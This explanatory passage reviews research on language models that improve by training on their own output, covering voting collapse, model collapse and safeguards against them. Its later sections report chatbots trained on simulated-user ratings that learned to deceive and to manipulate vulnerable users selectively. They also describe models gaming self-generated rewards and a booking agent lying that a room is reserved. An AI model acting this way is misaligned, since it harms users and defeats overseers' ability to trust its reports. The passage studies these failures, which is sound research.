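Sun and colleagues describe this process with two quantities. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a single answer. The verifier's uncertainty $U_v$ is the same average for answers that the model has selected from several attempts. Lower values are supposed to indicate greater ability. The difference, $G = U_s - U_v$, is the solver-verifier gap, and it drives the improvement:

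$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b.$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the training questions, $E$ is the pressure to improve, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Solving improves faster than checking, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap, whose solution is

$$G(t) \approx \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},$$

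where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. The solver's final uncertainty is

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right).$$

For example, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$, $k = 1$ and $b = 0$. If the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.8, both end up at 0.6, and the gap between them halves about every 2.8 passes. If the verifier had started at 0.9, the solver would have reached only 0.8. Once the attempt the model rates highest is no better than its ordinary answer, training on that attempt changes nothing. When $b$ is positive, improvement stops before the gap closes.

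In experiments with small Phi and Llama models, exponential curves fitted ten passes of training well. Without an answer key, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the competition problems it trained on rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The good fit doesn't prove the explanation, because almost any process that improves quickly and then levels off would produce a similar curve. The equations also measure confidence, and a model can become confident in a wrong answer, although here accuracy and confidence rose together.

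In a simulated consultation, hidden facts widen the gap because each new patient has a diagnosis that is available to the critic but not to the doctor agent. The critic has no such advantage in judging bedside manner, so the equations predict that progress there will slow once the doctor agent behaves as the critic would recommend.

### Making rare successes common

Even with a perfect check, a learner can be rewarded only for answers that it sometimes produces. To find out which those are, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. *Pass@K* is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

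$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A model that seems unable to solve a problem after a few attempts may therefore still be able to solve it occasionally.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its average chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises the first chance to 50% and reduces the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 25%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 50 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

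In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested whether self-training has this effect. The learner, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name or date, and had to write a program that applied it to other inputs. Software created each task by choosing a program at random and running it. This is like choosing a disease before writing the patient, except that the program's output was exactly right. An interpreter then checked the learner's program on examples it hadn't seen.

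In each round, the learner trained only on its own programs that had passed. Strozzi distinguishes *amplification*, in which a model gets better at what it could already do occasionally, from *compounding*, in which the gains accelerate or the model solves problems that were previously out of reach. After two rounds, the shares of tasks solved were:

| Tasks and attempts | Before self-training (%) | After self-training (%) |
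|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, 8 attempts | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easier tasks, 64 attempts | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder tasks, 8 attempts | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Harder tasks, 64 attempts | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Training amplified abilities the model already had. The trained model did better with eight attempts, but the original did better with 64, and this reversal appeared in all four independent training runs. The average gain also fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

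Amplification can still be very useful. A patient has one consultation, so a doctor agent that asks the right question nine times in ten is far better than one that asks it one time in ten. The loss matters more if the agent no longer considers a rare disease that it used to consider occasionally.

A second component of Strozzi's system shows how an external check can make a model a better judge. A critic built on the same model learned from programs that the interpreter had marked right or wrong. It then chose among programs that fitted both visible examples. When these programs disagreed on the hidden examples, the critic chose a correct one 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a simple selection rule. The critic started with knowledge similar to that of the other copy of the model, but it had learned from the interpreter's corrections.

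Two rounds on one kind of task can't show that gains from self-training never compound. Strozzi notes that the interpreter rewards only programs the model already produces, and that nothing in the method encourages the model to explore. He also discusses ProRL, which reports that much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks let a model solve problems the original model had failed at every attempt. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes the question as still in dispute and finds large differences between training runs of the same self-improvement method, so four runs are a small sample.

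### Fourteen digits with and without a check

Zenil and colleagues compared learning with and without an external check more directly. They chose 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits, selected a rule that fitted them, and then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds.

In the closed version, the program's current rule supplied the new digit. Such a digit always agrees with the rule that produced it, so it could never show that the rule was wrong. In the other two versions, the digit came from the real sequence, either at a random position or at the position where the likeliest rules disagreed most. The researchers then tested how well the program predicted 64 further digits:

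| Source of new digits | Accuracy | Hidden rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| Real sequence, random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| Real sequence, most uncertain position | 1.000 | 100% |

Closed training stayed near the 0.5 expected from guessing. In all three versions, the selected rule agreed perfectly with the digits the program had accepted, so internal consistency couldn't distinguish the failure from the successes.

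The task was extremely artificial, with no language model, no noise in the sequences, and the correct rule always among the candidates. The researchers' "verifier" also supplied true digits, which were new data. The comparison therefore shows the value of 14 real observations more than the value of checking the learner's own work. A patient's illness rarely follows one exact rule, and an X-ray result is much less conclusive than a digit.

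*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* reports a comparable experiment with a language model. The model practised on school mathematics for five rounds, and the researchers tested it on competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 41.4% when it trained on unchecked solutions. It rose to 46.2% when the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, and to 51.2% when the reasoning also had to pass several checks. At first, those checks rejected about a third of the solutions that had the right answer. A doctor agent could likewise name the right disease for a bad reason, and it would still be rewarded if the answer key contained only diagnoses.

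### Self-play with documents

Documents can supply new facts without a person writing the questions. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The Reasoner has to answer without seeing the passage. The model is trained in both roles by reinforcement learning.

The Reasoner earns 1 for matching the Challenger's answer and 0 otherwise. The Challenger, like GenEnv's task writer, earns most when the learner succeeds half the time. Its reward depends on $v$, the variance of the Reasoner's scores over eight attempts:

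$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

At a success rate of 50%, $v$ is 0.25 and the Challenger's reward is 1. The reward falls to about 0.67 at a success rate of 80% and to 0.04 at 100%.

The researchers used 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. On a range of published tests, the average score rose from 35.8 to 44.9 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 20.5 to 32.4 for an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model. All four models in the study did better with SPICE than with R-Zero, a form of self-play in which the model invents its questions without documents. They also did better with SPICE than when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions.

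The documents are an external check when the Reasoner has a fact wrong and the Challenger correctly copies that fact from a document. But the software accepts any question in the right format, and no independent step confirms that the answer follows from the passage. If the model misreads a passage, the Reasoner can earn a reward for making the same mistake, so Liu and colleagues' claim that this grounding prevents hallucination is too strong.

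Copying an answer from a document leaves less room for error than inventing a patient from an encyclopedia entry. Agent Hospital's document-based questions are therefore closer to SPICE than its simulated consultations are. Neither system can correct mistakes in its source documents.

### Rewards taken from the world

David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They think rewards should come from what happens in the environment, rather than from people who judge the system's actions before seeing the results. For example, a doctor agent might be rewarded based on a patient's blood pressure three months later instead of a physician's opinion of the consultation. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that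 learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's older view that the biggest advances in AI come from machines that learn for themselves with little built-in human knowledge.

Rewards based on real outcomes are attractive mainly because they can reveal errors that everyone shares. If doctors, textbooks and models all overrate a treatment, the patients' results can still show that it doesn't work, but a simulator built from the same textbooks can't.

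Silver and Sutton's example of the new approach is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, AlphaProof learned through continual interaction with a formal proving system. Such a system can reject a faulty proof in a fraction of a second, and the error harms no one. AlphaProof is therefore strong evidence that a system can learn from exact checks, but weaker evidence that it can learn from outcomes that are slow, uncertain and sometimes dangerous.

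Blood pressure after three months depends on diet, missed pills and chance as well as the doctor's advice. An agent could also lower it too far by prescribing too much. If the agent learned by trying treatments on patients, it would expose them to the danger that simulation was supposed to avoid. A hospital could use outcomes more cautiously by letting the agent practise in simulation, testing its new rules on past records it hadn't seen, and keeping only the rules that improved its decisions.

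## How unchecked training loops go wrong

Patients' outcomes take months to arrive and expert graders are expensive, so developers are tempted to let a model supply its own rewards. In the simplest method, majority voting, the model answers a question many times, software treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforcement learning makes the attempts that gave it more probable. For a while, this can work almost as well as using an answer key.

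### When agreement earns the reward

A vote among a model's attempts reliably picks the right answer only if the model gives that answer more often than any other. If its most common answer is wrong, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor agent sees a simulated patient who has pneumonia without a fever, and it diagnoses bronchitis 60% of the time and pneumonia 40% of the time. A vote among 15 attempts will choose bronchitis about 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 attempts will choose it about 98% of the time.

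Training on the result then strengthens the habit. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate by how much. Let $p$ be the probability of the winning answer and $\beta$ the penalty for moving away from the current model. The model that best satisfies the reward gives the winning answer with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

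If $\beta$ is 1, the probability of bronchitis rises from 0.60 to 0.80 in the first round, then to 0.92 and 0.97 in the next two. A real update moves the probability only part of this distance. But He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof, and both proofs hold whether or not the answer is right.

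He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of voting on a larger scale in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 32 attempts at each problem, and tested it on competition problems from outside the training set. At its peak, it was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did roughly as well as a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, it kept pace at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 updates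 and then became much worse, while the model trained with the correct answers kept improving slowly.

The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions, one about dissolving sugar in water and the other about the top speed of a wheel. In both cases, the model worked out the correct result but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

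Reinforcing the answers the model already gave most often can't fully explain this, because zero is very unlikely to have been its most common answer to both questions at the start. The proofs treat each question separately, but one set of weights has to handle thousands of questions, and giving the same answer to all of them is an easy way to make every vote unanimous. Voting only compares answers with each other, so a model can ignore the question without being penalised.

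Other rewards a model can generate for itself have similar problems. When He and colleagues compared voting with four measures of confidence, tuning the training settings for each, accuracy eventually fell with nearly all the settings they tried. Even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

The symptoms depended on the reward. One method rewarded the probability of the complete reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. If each fragment has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 10 fragments has a probability of 0.35 and a reply of 100 has a probability of 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short replies. Methods that rewarded low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times. A doctor agent with the first kind of reward would probably learn to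 cut its consultations short.

Supporters of voting can reply that the early gains are real and that collapse isn't inevitable. Shafayat and colleagues also trained their model on just the 30 problems of a single competition, without the answers. The model settled on one answer to each problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, there is nothing left to reinforce, so training more or less stops. With a constant supply of new problems, some disagreement always remains, and training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. A simulator that can generate unlimited patients would have the same effect.

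Training on a wrong answer doesn't always do harm. He and colleagues trained their model on each of six problems for which the best-rewarded attempt was usually wrong. Each time, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But the model had also begun to answer these two correctly in the earlier experiment, so it may already have been close to solving them.

### Losing the rare cases

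Training on a model's own output can also remove uncommon material, even if nobody grades or selects anything. Suppose a model generates 1,000 patients, each with the correct one-in-1,000 chance of having a certain disease. There is still a 37% chance that none of them has it. If the next model learns about illness only from these patients, it won't generate the disease, and neither will later models trained only on its output. The share of a common disease also drifts by chance from one model to the next, but it can recover as long as some cases remain.

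*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse and shows that even if every model copies its data perfectly, sampling alone will eventually leave only one kind of item. The chance that a particular disease is the one left equals its share of the original cases. Reaching that point can take very many generations, but the rare diseases tend to disappear early.

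The researchers tested the idea with a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this several times. They measured the damage with *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. When later generations learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These later models wrote more and more highly predictable passages, along with a few that the first model would almost never have produced.

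Mixing a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training data prevented most of this. Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference was large.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the original experiments were unrealistic because, in most of them, each generation's output replaced the earlier data, whereas new text on the internet accumulates beside old text. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories, initialising a new model for each generation. The models got steadily worse when generated stories replaced the previous set, but stayed as good as the first or improved slightly when the new stories were added to the originals and all the earlier generated ones.

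The researchers also trained models on equally large sets that contained only generated stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data wasn't the reason.

A simplified mathematical model helps to explain the three results. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then produces the data for the next one. If the first model's error is 1, the error after $n$ generations is about

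$$E_{\text{replace}} = n, \qquad E_{\text{larger, all generated}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

After 100 generations, the three sums are 100, about 5.2 and at most about 1.6. The second grows without limit, but very slowly. The third never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64. The original data make up a shrinking share of the growing collection, but they remain in it, and each new generation of data has less influence than the one before.

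Keeping the original data worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, the error still rose as data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. In a simulated clinic, the lost detail could be an unusual symptom that distinguishes two diseases.

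As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists it among the characteristic failures of systems with weak checks. Zhang and colleagues write in their review that larger models don't escape it and that even a very small share of generated data can trigger it, but they are summarising other people's experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no such decline in their language models when they kept the original data, although their face-generating models slowly got worse.

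Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In their mathematical analysis, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit. By this definition, a model whose error settled at 1.64 times its starting level would have avoided collapse, even though its first version was more accurate. There is fairly strong evidence that original data prevent a runaway decline, although the language models in these tests were tiny by current standards. There is weaker evidence on whether generated data cause some smaller, lasting damage.

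As Shafayat and colleagues point out, it is also uncertain how far these results apply to reinforcement learning, because the learner doesn't simply copy the text it generates. Rewards can reduce variety in a different way, by making successful approaches so common that the others disappear, as seems to have happened to Strozzi's programming model.

### A collapse that the grader recorded

Running a program against tests is a much stronger check than a vote. But *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that a model can get worse even with this check. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model practised on competitive programming problems, and a grader ran each program and returned 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The share that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200.

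Here the grader correctly gave lower rewards as the programs got worse, unlike in the collapse under voting, where the model kept earning a high reward for bad answers. Lin believes that training first strengthened useful skills, then went too far and narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns. The study measures the decline more thoroughly than it tests this explanation.

The fall from 81% comes from a single run. In the main experiments, Lin trained models for ten rounds of 20 updates each and repeated the whole sequence up to five times. On average, the pass rate peaked at 34.3% within a round and ended at 16.6%. No round lost more than 50 percentage points, so every drop was smaller than the one in the first example.

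Some of the average drop may be measurement noise. The highest of 20 readings will usually be above the true value by chance. If each reading varied by about 9 points around a constant pass rate, the peak would still exceed the final reading by about 17 points on average. Noise can't plausibly explain a fall from 81% to almost nothing, but it makes the smaller drops harder to interpret.

How bad the damage looked also depended on the test. After five rounds of ordinary training, the 7-billion-parameter models passed 12.3% of one set of held-out problems, far below the 37.7% scored by an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. On another set, the smaller models passed 41.5% and the larger one 34.2%.

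Lin acknowledges that the study covers one family of models and one kind of task, apart from a short trial with a single Gemma model, whose pass rate rose from 0% to 32.8% and then fell back to 0%. Most experiments used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that doesn't rescale scores within a group as GRPO does. Switching to GRPO raised the average pass rate at the end of a round to 20.4%, but the average drop from the peak was still 16.5 points, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE.

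Training against correct answers doesn't have to end this way. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the mathematics model trained against correct answers kept improving over a period in which the voting model collapsed. Lin's result shows that a reliable grader isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show that all training with one eventually fails. The grader marks the latest programs as failing, but someone still has to decide to stop, return to an earlier version or make smaller changes to the weights.

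Two short follow-up runs show how much this decision can matter. Lin continued training for 20 updates from the version saved at update 50, and it finished with a pass rate of 81%. The version saved at update 150 finished at 0%. If none of a model's attempts earns a reward, there is no signal for which attempts to reinforce, so a badly damaged model may be unable to recover through further training.

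### What simulated people can teach a model to do

A simulated person adds another danger, because the learner can change the person's opinion instead of doing a better job. Suppose a hotel booking fails, and the booking agent can either admit this or claim that the room is reserved. If the simulated traveller rates the agent at the end of the conversation, the false claim gets a higher rating. A real traveller would find out on arrival, but the simulation ends before then.

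In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When a small minority of users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and target them, while behaving normally with most of the others.

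This selective behaviour earns more reward than treating all users alike. Suppose that 98 of 100 simulated users reward honest advice, and two reward an agent that encourages them to do something harmful. An agent that is honest with everyone is rewarded by 98 users, one that encourages everyone to do harmful things is rewarded by two, and one that can tell the users apart is rewarded by all 100. The additional reward is small, but every update pushes the agent towards the selective behaviour.

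Such an agent is also hard to detect. A tester who reads 20 conversations with randomly chosen users has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The agent's average rating would be excellent, and it could pass a general honesty test if the questions resembled those ordinary users ask.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to compete for simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The trained models won more sales, votes and engagement. Although they had instructions to remain truthful, their sales pitches also contained more deceptive claims, and their election messages and posts contained more disinformation.

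The audiences in both studies were language models, so the results don't show how many real people the same messages would persuade. Simulated users may be unusually easy to please, as simulated customers were in the comparison with 451 people. But an agent that has learned to lie for a better rating is a problem even if its lies are clumsy, because it may still harm the few real users who believe it.

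A learner can also become less safe without any change to its weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that change through their own experience, by further training, storing memories, or creating tools and procedures for later use. It found that each of these could weaken safety behaviour, including in agents built on leading models, without anyone attacking them.

A customer-service agent's memory can give it a false idea of good service even if every stored conversation is accurate. If the agent stores its best-rated conversations, it will probably store many in which it gave a refund, because customers like refunds, and few in which it rightly refused one, because those tend to get low ratings. When the next customer complains about a late parcel, the agent retrieves the refund conversations and may offer money that the company's rules don't allow.

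Reading the entries in such a memory one at a time may not reveal the problem. A reviewer would also have to compare the stored conversations with the ones the software left out. Storing correct refusals alongside popular decisions would give the agent more balanced examples, but the designers would need some way other than customer ratings to decide which refusals were correct.

### Which safeguards have worked

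Stopping training early is the best-supported way to keep the benefits of voting. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on every other test. A small set of problems with answers can therefore show when to stop training on a much larger set without answers, as long as the small set resembles the rest.

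A set of this size can reveal a collapse but not a slight decline. If the model attempts each of 174 problems once and gets half of them right, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points. A fall from 50% to 25% would be obvious, but a fall from 50% to 47% could easily be chance. Repeating the attempts reduces the error from the model's randomness but not the error from the choice of problems. Rare cases are especially hard to check, because a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 will usually be absent from a set of 174.

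Lin tested a stopping rule on the programming models. After each round, the software restored the best version and set the length of the next round to the number of updates that version had needed, plus three. A second safeguard was a controller that acted between rounds. It started the next round from the best version, and shortened or rejected a training plan if too little of the previous peak had survived. The average pass rates after ten rounds were:

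| Training method | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| REINFORCE with the controller | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| REINFORCE with the stopping rule | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with the stopping rule | not tested | 17.0 |

The stopping rule nearly doubled the larger model's final pass rate with REINFORCE. That result rests on only three runs, and the uncertainty range with the rule (14.1% to 28.0%) overlaps the range without it (5.2% to 18.3%). With GRPO, the rule helped in two of three runs. In the third, the pass rate fell to zero in the last round, after nine rounds without a collapse. The controller's advantage with the smaller model is better established, because it held up when Lin compared matching pairs of runs.

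None of these averages for the larger model is above the 25.0% it scored before training, so the safeguards reduced the damage but didn't make repeated practice produce a lasting improvement on this measure. They also triggered late, because on average about 78% of the drop from a round's peak to its end came in a single update, which leaves little time for a rule that requires a steady decline. Saving versions often is therefore more useful than trying to stop at the right moment.

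Penalties for drifting away from an earlier model worked less well. In a separate comparison by Lin, the programming model finished its third round of 50 updates with a pass rate of 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed one and 0% with one that grew from round to round. The model without a penalty had finished its first two rounds at 6% and 75%, so the results vary too much to prove that penalties do harm, but neither penalty prevented the collapse. He and colleagues also tried penalties of different strengths in their tests of self-generated rewards, but none reliably solved the problem.

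Freezing the judge works better against collapse by agreement. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers and trained it against them. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the answer key, and training became much more stable. Accuracy was about as high as with continually updated votes. However, a frozen judge keeps its original mistakes. If the untrained doctor agent votes for bronchitis when the patient has pneumonia, the stored answer will be bronchitis throughout training.

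Choosing easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's attempts agreed most. The model made three training passes through these without collapsing and did about as well as one trained on the whole set with correct answers. High agreement usually meant that the model was right, but not always. A problem on which the model firmly holds a false belief would look easy and stay in the training set. In medicine, the selection would also tend to remove unusual patients, who are often the ones an agent most needs to practise on.

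Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues both support keeping original real data in every round of training as a safeguard, and AMIE's training did so with real consultations. But old records can't cover a new disease or a change in how customers complain, so a system used for years also needs new data. The accumulation experiments reused the same original data and didn't test how often new data would be needed.

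A separate judge can help if it recognises mistakes that the learner and simulator miss. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues rank checks by strength, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers down to a model's assessment of itself, and find that systems with stronger checks have improved more. Early results from He and colleagues suggest that rewards based on checking a solution, rather than on the model's confidence in it, can keep producing gains without the usual collapse. Both findings favour tasks such as programming and mathematics, where checking is often much easier than solving.

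Such a judge is harder to build for conversations. Williams and colleagues tried safety training and using other language models as judges to remove manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation. A judge that removes only the obvious cases leaves the subtler ones in the training data, and the chatbot is still rewarded for them.

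Testing a conversational agent with people who have no part in its training is a better way to tell whether it has improved than looking at its training rewards. For example, Suh and colleagues tested a prompted user simulator that gave an assistant rising rewards, but real people liked that assistant no better than the untrained one.

Human evaluation is too slow and expensive to run after every update, and the agent could collapse suddenly between two evaluations. Developers could save versions frequently, use automatic tests to discard the obviously damaged ones, and have people talk to a few of the rest before choosing which to keep. They would need different people or new cases each time, because repeatedly choosing versions by the same small panel's ratings would gradually fit the agent to that panel's tastes.
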